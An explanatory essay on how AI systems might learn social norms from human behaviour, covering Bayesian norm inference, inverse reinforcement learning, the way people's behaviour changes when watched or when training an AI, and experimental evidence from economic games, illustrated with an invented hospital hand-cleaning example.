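# Learning norms from people who know an AI is watching

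## How an AI learns a norm from behavior, and why it matters what people know

Norm learning is the attempt to teach a machine a community's unwritten rules through people's behavior, so that programmers don't have to write the rules down. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the task to a first day of work at a care home. A new employee must learn where to walk without disturbing residents and when it is acceptable to change the television channel, mostly by watching colleagues and noticing who gets told off. A care robot would face the same task. But the people it watches, its demonstrators, may know that it is learning from them, and this can change how they behave.

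Li and colleagues define a norm as a public classification of behavior into permissible and impermissible, which the community backs with visible sanctions. Nothing physically prevents a violation. The sanctions distinguish a norm from a mere regularity, since most people in a corridor may keep to the left without anyone minding if you don't. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, likewise set statistical regularities aside and treat norms as constraints that everyone in a given setting shares. A program requires a more exact definition. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, write a norm as a function that takes a person's history of actions and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. A programmer can then list many candidate norms and work out which actions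 each would make likely.

### From actions to a norm

Tan and Ong use a scene in a cafeteria to show how each new action should change an observer's belief about whether a norm exists. The cafeteria is in a foreign country and has a tray rack at the far end but no signs. One diner carries a tray all the way to the rack, perhaps because there is a norm of returning trays, or perhaps because this person likes things tidy. A second diner leaves a tray on the table, and a third scolds the second for it.

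Bayes' rule fixes how far the belief should move. In words: take how plausible each candidate norm was beforehand, multiply by how probable that candidate made the behavior you saw, and rescale so that the results add up to one. In symbols, with N for a norm and b for the observed behavior:

$$P(N \mid b) = \frac{P(b \mid N)\,P(N)}{\sum_{N'} P(b \mid N')\,P(N')}$$

P(N) is the prior, the belief before the observation. P(b | N) is the likelihood, the probability of the behavior if N is the norm. P(N | b) is the posterior, the belief afterwards.

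Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of diners in the cafeteria return their trays if a norm requires it and 30% do so if none does, and that the observer starts at even odds. When the first diner returns a tray, the probability of a norm rises to 73%. When the second leaves a tray behind, it falls to 43%. Now suppose a bystander would scold the second diner 30% of the time if the norm exists and 2% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing the scolding raises the probability to 92%. It raises the probability so much because scolding would be very unusual without the norm. Behavior that is equally likely under every candidate doesn't change the probabilities, however much of it the observer sees.

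People's judgments move in these directions. Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans about a tray scene and a littering scene. Participants' belief in the norm fell after a violation and rose again after someone objected to it. In the littering scene, models that included both norms and personal desires matched participants' judgments better than models with only one of the two. The results for the tray scene were less clear, because a model with desires alone did about as well as one of the models that included both.

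An observer can separate norms from desires because norms are shared. One diner may return a tray because she enjoys it, but it would be strange if forty unrelated diners all enjoyed it. Oldenburg and Tan built this idea into simulated agents, each of which assumes that everyone else already knows the norms and mostly complies. They concede that the assumption can be false, since the others may be guessing too, but it let their agents learn from orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error.

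Language models are not yet good at learning norms from behavior. In NormGym, a model spends 200 steps in a simulated community with an arbitrary hidden norm and then has to complete errands without breaking it. The strongest model that Li and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of test episodes on a familiar floor plan. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but this rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. The models' beliefs improved mainly after they broke the norm themselves and hardly at all after other agents complied with it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief despite 173 moves by other agents that contradicted it.

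### From actions to goals

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, which here is the probability that a person returns the tray if the norm exists. This usually comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the goals that would explain observed behavior. IRL represents those goals as a reward function, which gives each situation or action a numerical score. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for behavior that earns a high total score.

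Researchers recover a reward instead of just copying actions because the reward carries over to new situations. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) had 300 people play a cooking game in which a player could give up time to pass onions to a worse-placed neighbor. Participants who identified as Latino shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and those who identified as White shared 0.14. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn a reward function from each group. The agent with the Latino group's function favored sharing more than the other agent did, both in six new kitchen layouts and in a different game about donating money, although the researchers matched the relevant features by hand for the money game.

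Behavior alone can't identify a single reward, because a large set of reward functions makes the same behavior optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) identified this as a key difficulty in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The diner at the rack, for example, may care about the staff or may dread being scolded. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute a probability for every candidate reward, using the rule above with R in place of N.

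Their likelihood rests on an assumption that people choose better actions more often, though not always. Its standard form is the Boltzmann formula:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and Q(s,a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking that action and choosing well from then on. The number β measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at large β they almost always choose the best one. If one of two actions is better by one unit of reward, a person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time and a person with β = 3 takes it 95% of the time. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) instead divides by a parameter λ, so a larger λ means more randomness. The formula is still commonly used, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)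 adopts it as the standard model.

Oldenburg and Tan subtract a penalty from an agent's reward whenever it breaks a norm that it believes in. If returning a tray takes effort c and the penalty for leaving it is v, then returning it is better than leaving it by v − c where the norm exists, and worse by c where it doesn't. With β = 1, c = 0.85 and v = 2.23, the Boltzmann formula gives return rates of 80% and 30%, the figures in the cafeteria example. The model of choice thus provides the likelihoods that Bayes' rule uses to form a belief about the norm.

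### The variable that most learners leave out

If a manager stands beside the tray rack, returning the tray also spares the diner an awkward moment, worth, say, 1.5 units. In a cafeteria with no norm, this raises the share of diners who return their trays from 30% to about 66%. A learner that has only the two original likelihoods will conclude that there is a norm. If 13 of the first 20 diners return their trays, it will put the odds in favor of a norm at more than 50 to 1, and if 26 of the first 40 do, at nearly 2,900 to 1.

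Collecting more of the same data makes this worse. Ordinary slips, such as a forgotten tray, average out over many observations, and β accounts for them. The manager's effect doesn't average out, because it pushes everyone in the same direction. Since the formula has no term for the manager, the learner has to attribute the extra returns to the norm, a stronger desire, or a more reliable chooser.

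People's behavior depends on the situation, the norm, and what they know about being observed. The observation regime is what demonstrators were told, which may be nothing (covert), that they are under observation (announced), or that they are to teach (taught). It is only a proxy for what they believe, because people who were told nothing may still notice a camera. A full likelihood would be P(b | s, N, o), the probability of behavior b given situation s, norm N, and regime o. Most learners use P(b | s, N), which leaves out the regime. The mathematics allows o to be added, but someone has to record it and find out how behavior varies with it.

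The omission goes back to the method's founding assumptions. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximize one reward and follows a fixed policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Ho and colleagues observe that IRL work typically assumes experts are only doing the task, not showing anyone how to do it. Recent experiments have the same gap. The background agents in NormGym follow scripts, so they behave the same whether or not a newcomer is watching. The players in the cooking game had agreed to be in an experiment, but the 18 numbers that described the game to the learner did not include that fact. The two groups of players can still be compared because they played under the same conditions, but we don't know how much either group would share with no researcher watching.

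A slightly wrong model of human behavior might still give a roughly right answer. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that every IRL method needs a model linking behavior to reward and that no realistic model will be free of error, so what matters is which errors the inference can tolerate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that the inference can be highly brittle when the model is wrong. Researchers have already refined the standard model to account for how people discount the future and treat risk. They should also account for the observation regime, arguably more urgently, because collecting the data can itself change the behavior.

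### Teaching, the observer effect and steering

Knowing about the learner can change behavior in at least three ways.

The most benign reason people act differently when watched is to teach the observer. Ho and colleagues give the example of a cook who has just handled raw chicken. Alone, the cook washes up efficiently and moves on. This is doing, or performing a task for its own sake. With a novice in the kitchen, the cook washes thoroughly and visibly to teach that raw meat must not touch other food. This is showing, or performing a task so that an observer learns from it. Ho and colleagues model showing as choosing the actions that would best lead an observer to infer the right reward.

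The observer effect is a change in behavior that comes from knowing that one is watched. A driver who slows down beside a parked police car does so without meaning to teach anyone. The effect is well known in hospitals. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a paper on AI recording in pediatric emergency care, cites a measurement of 3.75 hand-hygiene events per hour when clinicians were observed and 1.48 when they were not. It warns that a model trained on such recordings would "encode performance rather than practice."

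Steering means changing one's behavior so that the AI learns a norm that serves one's own interests. Two people share a flat with a thermostat that learns by averaging the temperatures they choose. One wants 18 degrees and sets 18. The other wants 21, works out that the thermostat averages their settings, and sets 24. The thermostat settles on 21. Its record of the settings is accurate, but the second person's setting isn't the temperature that person finds comfortable.

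The three differ in the person's aim, which is usually invisible. An unusually long hand-wash could be a lesson, a reaction to the camera, or an attempt to get the robot to hold colleagues to a stricter rule. A learner can tell a good deal about the norm from a lesson if it recognizes it as one, while a reaction to the camera may be better evidence of what people think they ought to be seen doing. Steering is evidence of what somebody wants from the AI. One person can also have more than one of these motives. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found in five experiments with a bargaining game that people do change their behavior in order to train an AI.

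### The hospital ward

One example will serve from here on, and all of its numbers are invented. A hospital wants a robot that fetches supplies and helps patients sit up to follow the ward's hand-cleaning norm. The robot is to learn the norm by watching the staff, and it considers two candidates:

- Norm 1: clean your hands before touching a patient.
- Norm 2: clean your hands before touching a patient, and also when merely passing through a patient's room.

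The true norm is Norm 1. In situation A, a staff member is about to touch a patient, and in situation B, a staff member passes through the room without touching anyone. The table gives the share of occasions on which staff clean their hands.

| | Situation A: about to touch a patient | Situation B: passing through |
|---|---|---|
| Unwatched staff | 60% | 10% |
| Watched staff | 90% | 35% |

Watched staff know that someone is observing them, while unwatched staff don't. The staff, patients and sink positions are the same in both rows. Even unwatched staff don't follow Norm 1 exactly. They skip many of the cleanings it requires because they are busy or forget, and they sometimes clean their hands in passing out of habit.

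Both norms require clean hands in situation A, so the robot has to tell them apart mainly by what staff do in situation B. Being watched also makes a larger proportional difference in situation B, where the rate rises from 10% to 35%, or three and a half times the original rate, even though the staff's actual norm doesn't require clean hands there. In situation A, the rate rises by half, from 60% to 90%.

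## Decide which norm the AI should learn

When staff on the hospital ward pass through a patient's room, they clean their hands 10% of the time if nobody is watching and 35% of the time if somebody is. Whether the watched figure is biased, and by how much, depends on what the hospital wants to estimate, because bias is the difference between an estimate's average value and the quantity being estimated. If the hospital wants to know how often staff clean their hands when left alone, 35% is 25 points too high. If it wants to know how often they do so in front of others, 35% is right. If it has decided that the robot should clean its hands on every pass, 35% is 65 points too low and the unwatched figure is 90 points too low.

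Each of these answers assumes a different target. The practised norm is the rule that describes what people do when they think nobody is watching. The professed norm is the rule people endorse, or act on when others can see them. The norm wanted for the AI is the rule people want the AI to follow, which may differ from the rule they follow or endorse for themselves. The same change in behavior can bring the data closer to one target and take it further from another:

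| Target | Teaching | Observer effect | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised norm | Away: people exaggerate and leave out their shortcuts | Away | Away |
| Professed norm | Toward, though exaggeration can overshoot | Toward, if the watcher belongs to the group whose approval matters | Usually away |
| Norm wanted for the AI | Toward, if people show what the AI should do and not what a person should do | Either way | Toward what one person wants, often away from what the group wants |

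The table assumes a learner that takes behavior at face value. The observer effect can move behavior toward or away from the norm wanted for the AI. If people clean their hands more when they know they are being watched, the extra cleaning helps if the hospital wants a strict robot and hurts if it wants one that doesn't stop at every sink.

### What people do and what they approve of

In 1990 the social psychologist Robert Cialdini and two colleagues drew a related distinction between descriptive norms, which are what people regularly do, and injunctive norms, which are what people think one ought to do. Most staff on the ward walk through a room without stopping at the sink. You can't learn from counting hand-washings whether their colleagues think less of them for it. The practised norm is roughly a descriptive norm for when no one is watching, and the professed norm is closer to an injunctive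 one.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one should do. On her account, a social norm exists when enough people prefer to follow a rule if they hold both expectations about it. This matters to anyone learning from behavior, because people can act on false expectations.

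When a survey asks about normative expectations, respondents lose nothing by giving whichever answer sounds best. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, paid people for correctly guessing how others would answer. Their 199 participants read about someone who could share $10 with a stranger, then rated every possible choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenters drew one choice at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. A respondent who saw nothing wrong with keeping all the money would still have a better chance of the bonus by predicting that others would condemn it.

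This makes the method incentive-compatible, meaning that respondents earn most by giving their honest best guess about what others will answer. But respondents could match each other on any answer, so the method relies on the shared norm being the most obvious thing to match on. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because people might have converged on it simply for being in the middle.

They scored the four ratings from −1 to 1 and called the average for an action N(a). If the person started with all $10 and gave $2 away, the average was −0.44. If both people started with $5 and the person took $3, it was −0.67, although in both cases one ended up with $8 and the other with $2. So the ratings capture rules about actions and not just about outcomes. Krupka and Weber then assumed that people care about both money and appropriateness:

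$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a)$$

π(a) is the money a person gets from action a, V is the value they place on that money, and γ is how much they care about doing what others consider appropriate. With ratings from people who never played the game, this formula explained much of how players' choices changed between versions of the game. Players were willing to give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

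The hospital could use the same task by paying nurses to match each other's ratings of walking through a room without cleaning one's hands, but it would have to say whose ratings they should match. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate tipping and punctuality by matching either a fellow participant from the same university or one selected by place of birth. Nurses could likewise try to match other nurses and then the infection-control team. A personal stake doesn't seem to distort the ratings much. In *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) got stable ratings of money-sharing from people who divided the money, people who received it and outsiders. But those ratings weren't used to train an AI, so the raters had no reason to try to influence one.

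### What an audience reveals

People adjust even their moral judgments to suit an audience. *The strategic moral self* (Rom and Conway, 2018) studied dilemmas in which harming someone brings about a better overall outcome, such as smothering a crying baby to save a group. People who accept the harm come across as colder but more competent than people who refuse it. In one study, 120 German participants rated harm as more acceptable when the researchers said they were measuring logical reasoning (4.74 on a seven-point scale) than when they said they were measuring emotional competency (4.06).

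That result could also have arisen because the word "logical" made people think about the problem differently. Rom's dissertation, *Impression Formation and Impression Management*, contains the full set of studies, including a later one designed to check this. In it, 200 Americans imagined an interview for a scholarship they badly wanted, from a foundation looking for either good-natured listeners or skilled thinkers. Participants gave their private answer to a dilemma, the answer they thought the interviewers expected, and the answer they would give in the interview. Higher numbers mean more acceptance of harm.

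| What the foundation valued | Private answer | Answer they thought interviewers expected | Answer in the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being good-natured, helpful and a good listener | 5.28 | 4.60 | 4.37 |
| Being skilled, ambitious and a good thinker | 5.16 | 5.64 | 5.40 |

Private answers barely differed between the two groups, so the wording hadn't changed what people thought. The groups' public answers moved in opposite directions, each toward what that group believed the interviewers wanted to hear. Someone who saw only the private and public answers could have worked out which way each foundation leaned.

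This suggests that the gap between watched and unwatched behavior is useful as well as a nuisance, because its direction and size are evidence of what people believe others approve of.

Krupka and Weber's formula offers one way to interpret the gap on the ward. If being watched makes staff care more about appropriateness, γ rises by some amount δ, and cleaning's advantage over skipping grows by δ times the difference in N between them. Under the Boltzmann formula, the logarithm of the odds of cleaning rises in proportion to that added advantage. Before touching a patient, the odds of cleaning rise from 1.5 (60%) to 9 (90%), which raises the logarithm by 1.79. In passing, they rise from 0.11 (10%) to 0.54 (35%), which raises it by 1.58. Dividing the second increase by the first cancels β and δ and gives 0.88. On this reading, staff believe their watchers mind a skipped cleaning in passing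 almost 90% as much as a skipped cleaning before touching a patient.

The rise of 1.58 may only show that staff are afraid of getting into trouble, and the watcher on the ward may affect them as the manager beside the tray rack does. Staff may not even know which occasions the watcher counts, so they might clean their hands every time to be safe.

Norms can involve punishment too, however. Krupka and Weber trace the power of norms partly to people's willingness to punish those who break them, and Li and colleagues made sanctions part of their definition. The distinction depends on who would punish and whether the rest of the group agrees with it. A colleague's dirty look is evidence of the ward's norm, while a formal report is evidence of the auditor's rule. The hospital can test how much formal penalties matter by changing who watches. If staff clean their hands in passing about 35% of the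 time in front of a visiting student who has no power over them, fear of formal penalties explains little of the gap. If the rate drops back toward 10%, that fear explains most of it. The scholarship study can't help here, because its imaginary applicants had a prize to win and may not have cared about the interviewers' approval for its own sake.

People may also be wrong about what others approve of. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a rule but each believes that the others accept it. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. Similarly, every nurse on the ward could think that cleaning one's hands in passing is pointless, assume that colleagues value it, and do it whenever colleagues are around. This mistake would be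 hard to correct, because a nurse mostly sees colleagues when they can see her too, and so rarely learns what they do when nobody is watching.

I think this objection does more damage than the one about punishment, but it doesn't make the gap worthless.

People can misjudge what their audience wants, so the gap can show only what staff believe their watchers want, which may not be what anyone on the ward wants. When staff misjudge this, the rule they follow in public differs from the rule they endorse, and "the professed norm" could mean either one. The matching task can't detect the problem, because respondents who share the same mistake still match one another and collect the bonus. The hospital would also have to ask staff anonymously what they themselves think and compare those answers with the ones from the matching task. People do sometimes guess correctly, though. In another of the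 dilemma studies that Rom describes, participants who refused to do harm expected others to see them as warmer, and observers did see such people that way.

### Different rules for machines

Even a perfect record of what staff do and approve of would only describe rules for people. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 participants. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to sacrifice one person to save several, and they blamed a robot more than a human for not doing so.

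Later work has narrowed that difference. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave 1,002 American adults a story about a runaway mine train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it toward one. The share who thought it permissible to divert the train was 71.1%, whether a repairman or a repair robot did it. Chen and Xie also cite a 2025 paper in which Malle and colleagues found across thirteen studies that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in such dilemmas. People still blame a human less than a robot for doing nothing. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz report similar blame judgments for robots in the United States and Japan.

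But when Chen and Xie added to their story that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the share of people who thought it could permissibly divert the train fell to 61.8%. When they asked whether the engineers could permissibly program it to do so, 62.9% said yes, which was also a drop but fell just short of statistical significance. One explanation they offer is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. They didn't specify whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data, so it's unclear whether people would react the same way to a robot that had learned by watching.

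*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes findings from nursing, which is closer to hand-cleaning than train dilemmas are. People accept a human nurse's decision to medicate a patient by force, but not a machine's. They do accept both nurses and machines disobeying an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. A robot that learned about forced medication by watching nurses could therefore learn the human norm correctly and still do something people won't accept from a robot.

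The answer can also depend on who has to live with the machine. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found that people considered it about as moral for a car's algorithm to sacrifice its passenger to save pedestrians as for a human driver to sacrifice themselves. They were more willing to have the law require this of algorithms than of drivers, although average support stayed below the midpoint of the scale. But they said they were less likely to buy such a car. On a 100-point scale, the median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save more lives, and 50 for one that protected its passengers. These purchases were hypothetical. In an experiment with real money, however, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, found that people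 trained an AI the same way for themselves and for others.

### A target for the ward robot

Staff and patients will judge the ward robot as a robot, so the norm that matters in the end is the one people want the AI to follow. The hospital has to ask them what that norm is, because watching staff only shows how people behave. It should ask nurses, patients and the infection-control team about situations A and B, keep their answers anonymous, and tell them that engineers will train the robot, since knowing this may change their answers.

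Suppose they say that the robot must always clean its hands before touching a patient but needn't when passing through, because a robot that stops at every sink will bring supplies late. That is Norm 1, which is also the staff's practised norm, so on this question the robot can learn what people want from it by learning what staff do when nobody is watching.

The AI should learn when the rule applies, not how often people follow it. A robot that copied unwatched staff would skip 40% of the cleanings required before touching a patient. One that infers the norm can treat those omissions as lapses and follow the rule every time.

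Even if the hospital can survey people, watching them is still useful. A survey would take less work if there were only two candidate norms and two situations, but a real ward has many small rules, most of which staff would struggle to list, and a survey can cover only some of them. The hospital can use a survey to find out where the practised norm matches the norm wanted for the AI. The robot can then learn the details from behavior where the two match, and the hospital should write the rule itself where they differ, as with forced medication.

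A different hospital might reasonably choose the professed norm, for instance because patients will see the robot pass their beds and worry if it hasn't cleaned its hands. The watched figures would then be the better data. For this ward the target is the practised norm, so the extra 25 points in situation B are an error that makes the robot more likely to learn Norm 2.

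## Test whether people act differently when they know an AI is learning

Staff on the ward clean their hands more often when someone is observing them, but the hospital can't infer from this how they will behave around a robot that learns from them. The robot won't report them to a manager, as an observer might, but an observer leaves at the end of the shift, while the robot may repeat what it learned from them for years. Staff could reasonably ignore the robot, or take more care around it than around a person.

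Two groups of researchers have studied this question with games played for real money. The group in St. Louis found that people who know they are training an AI will give up money to make it fairer. The group in Frankfurt and Lyon found no detectable change in people's choices when it told them those choices would also train an AI for strangers. The two groups made different comparisons, so their findings don't necessarily conflict.

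### Turning down money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people reject more offers to split money when an AI is learning from them. In their first experiment, 213 people recruited online each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from other people and half from an AI. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI that they would encounter in a later session. The other 103 heard nothing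 about training.

The people training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did, while the two groups treated fair offers alike. The size of the difference follows from the t statistic that the researchers report. For groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it converts to a standardized difference:

$$d = t\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

This d is the gap between the two group averages in standard deviations. With t = 2.62, d is about 0.36. If rejection rates followed a bell curve, the average person training the AI would have rejected unfair offers more often than 64% of the control group.

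These participants expected to meet the AI again, so they may have been trying to get better offers for themselves later. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who knew that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. The effect size relative to the control group was about d = 0.62 for people training an AI for themselves and 0.69 for people training one for others, a difference that could easily have been chance (p = 0.69). Both training groups also turned down more $4 offers than the control group, although the researchers had classed those offers as fair.

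The hope that strangers will do the same for them probably doesn't explain why people train an AI for strangers either. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes another version in which participants learned that nobody in the study would ever meet the AI, and the results were much the same.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three later experiments in which participants trained an AI to respond to proposals rather than make them. For a participant who was offered $2 and would later make proposals to the AI, accepting was the profitable choice in both sessions. It brought in $2 immediately and taught the AI to settle for $2, which would leave $8 for the participant. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

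That is good evidence that participants weren't calculating personal gain. It is weaker evidence that they acted on intuition, because a person could also think carefully and decide that an AI ought to refuse bad deals. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), the researchers hadn't asked participants about their motives. Kool suggested in the article that participants may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for the future.

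The ultimatum game also has an unusually obvious right answer. Treiman and colleagues recount that in 2016 Microsoft had to shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because Twitter users were deliberately teaching it to be racist and antisemitic. Even well-meaning people may teach an AI different things when they disagree about what it should do, and ward staff may well disagree about cleaning hands in passing.

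The participants didn't give up much, either. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so an offer of $3 was worth at most 15 cents. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer lost 5 cents on average. People accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if people had to give up more to teach the AI. For example, a nurse who cleans her hands on every pass through a room gives up time throughout her shift.

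### Whether training matters apart from being watched

In both 2023 experiments, the people training an AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that the AI was learning from the offer. The control group saw neither. The picture itself may have changed how people acted by making them feel watched, and these experiments can't separate that effect from the effect of training an AI.

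The St. Louis group later ran the game without the picture. People training the AI still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. So the effect doesn't depend on the webcam. But telling people their choices will train an AI also reminds them that someone is recording those choices. To find out how much that reminder contributes, a researcher needs a third group who aren't training an AI but know someone will look at their choices.

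*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) offers a model for such a group. Participants answered questions and could then switch to an AI's recommendation. Some were told that a member of the research team would review how they used the AI. The reviewer had no influence on their pay, which depended only on performance in the task. When the recommendation differed from their first answer, participants in the control group switched 79% of the time. Those under review switched 6.9 percentage points less often and got fewer answers right as a result. The task was different from the ultimatum game, so one can't subtract the 6.9 points from the effect in that game. But the prospect of review alone changed people's choices, and a training notice could work partly in the same way.

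Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, come closer to separating awareness from training. In the first of two experiments, they varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

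People who opted in without reading the notice did not change their behavior, which suggests that a vague sense of being recorded isn't enough. However, participants chose whether to read it, and people who read notices may also be more likely to reject bad offers. The second experiment compared brief and detailed notices. People spent about as long on each, and their behavior changed by similar amounts.

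Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. Someone who repeatedly sees a stingy offer next to a reminder about AI training could easily guess what the study is about. The people who opted in without reading are some evidence against this, because they knew about the training and didn't act as the researchers hoped. But those who did read had more information to guess from. In 2023, Treiman and colleagues also didn't tell participants how the AI would learn, so each person had to imagine what a rejection would teach it.

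The studies from 2025 and 2026 support the original finding, but the same three researchers ran them using the same task, the ultimatum game. A study by a different team, using a different task, would add more than another ultimatum game study.

### Changes that outlast the training

Treiman and colleagues (2024) invited participants back for a second session and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one earlier kept playing the same way. According to GovTech, the sessions were two or three days apart, and the first lasted only about five minutes.

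The researchers describe the new behavior as habitual, but five minutes is not long to form a habit. People may instead want to be consistent with what they did last time, or thinking about what an AI should learn may have changed their minds about which offers to accept. In each case, once people have trained an AI, their behavior is no longer reliable evidence of how they would have acted otherwise. So the hospital can't have nurses teach the robot in March and then use the same nurses as its comparison group in April. It has to record their ordinary behavior before they teach the robot, or use different people for the comparison.

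A lasting change may also alter the norm that the AI is supposed to learn, which is a harder problem. Treiman gives the example of St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights. If people drove with special care while training a self-driving car, she says, the car might learn to stop where other drivers don't expect it to, which could be more dangerous. But if those drivers kept driving that carefully afterwards, a car that stopped would fit in better. Similarly, nurses might begin cleaning their hands in passing for the robot's benefit and keep the habit. The robot would then be right to conclude that staff follow Norm 2, although the hospital had found that people wanted it to follow Norm 1.

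### When everyone knows that an AI is learning

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. Both members of each pair first earned the money by searching for strings of digits, a tedious task. The dictator then made 30 choices, each between two ways of dividing it. The option the researchers call selfish always gave the dictator at least as much as the other.

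A random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees, then used these 30 choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st. The researchers paid both players according to that prediction and one of the dictator's own choices, drawn at random, so the algorithm's decision counted for as much money as the dictator's.

The study had 161 dictators in five groups. In their companion study (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025, *European Economic Review*), the researchers varied pivotality, or how much one person's behavior determines what the AI learns. The table combines results from both studies and covers only the choices in which the dictator could gain at the other player's expense.

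| What the dictators' choices did | Number of dictators | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| Trained an AI that decided for their own pair (baseline) | 34 | 66% |
| Trained an AI for their own pair and helped train one for a future pair | 34 | 68% |
| Trained both AIs, and the dictator also received half of the future dictator's payoff | 30 | 73% |
| Trained both AIs, and the dictator received half of either the future dictator's or the future receiver's payoff, with equal chances | 31 | 48% |
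| Trained an AI for their own pair, which might swap the two players' payoffs | 32 | 58% |
| Trained an AI that decided only for another pair | 30 | 69% |
| Supplied half of an AI's training data | 34 | 80% |
| Supplied 1% of an AI's training data | 29 | 80% |

Telling dictators that their choices would also affect a future pair made little difference, with 68% of their choices selfish against 66% in the baseline group (p = 0.71). But the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 10 points less selfish to about 15 points more. Klockmann and colleagues had planned for 30 dictators per group because they calculated that this would reveal a difference of about 7 points. That is roughly right for 900 independent choices per group, but one person's 30 choices tend to resemble each other. Judging by the spread they found, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about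 11 points or more across all 30 choices.

The largest change came when dictators had a stake in the future pair's earnings but didn't know which player's payoff they would share. Selfish choices fell from 73% to 48%, a standardized difference of about 1.4. These dictators also took 41% longer to make each choice. The researchers compare this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing what position they will have in it.

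Some of that change is self-interest, since generosity toward the receiver might pay off for the dictator. A dictator who cared only about money would have given up the selfish option in 6 of the 30 choices, a fall of 20 percentage points. The actual fall across all 30 choices was 14 points. Klockmann and colleagues still argue that money isn't the whole explanation. They used the full pattern of choices to estimate how much weight dictators gave to the other player's payoff, and that weight rose by more than the possible swap would justify.

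A better test of their argument is to compare these dictators with those who faced a swap but had no future pair to consider. Financial incentives alone should have made the group with the future pair more selfish, because the swap affected a smaller part of their earnings. Instead, they were less selfish, at 48% against 58%. The difference was significant at the 5% level before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.039), but not after. This is suggestive evidence that people will take responsibility for what an AI does to others when they might be among the people it harms.

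### Sharing responsibility with other trainers

When dictators supplied only 1% of the training data, 80% of their choices were selfish, 14 points more than in the baseline group (a standardized difference of about 0.6). Both studies share the same 34 baseline dictators, so an unusually generous baseline would exaggerate the result. However, three other groups also had an AI that learned from them alone and faced no possible swap, and their rates of selfish choices were 68%, 69% and 73%. Averaging these three groups with the baseline shrinks the gap to about 11 points.

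Supplying half of the data had the same effect as supplying 1%. If dictators were carefully weighing their influence, we would expect those who supplied half to fall between those who supplied 1% and those who supplied all of it. Klockmann and colleagues think that dictators used the presence of other trainers as an excuse, which fits the pattern because one other person may be enough of an excuse. But with about 30 dictators in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference between half and 1%.

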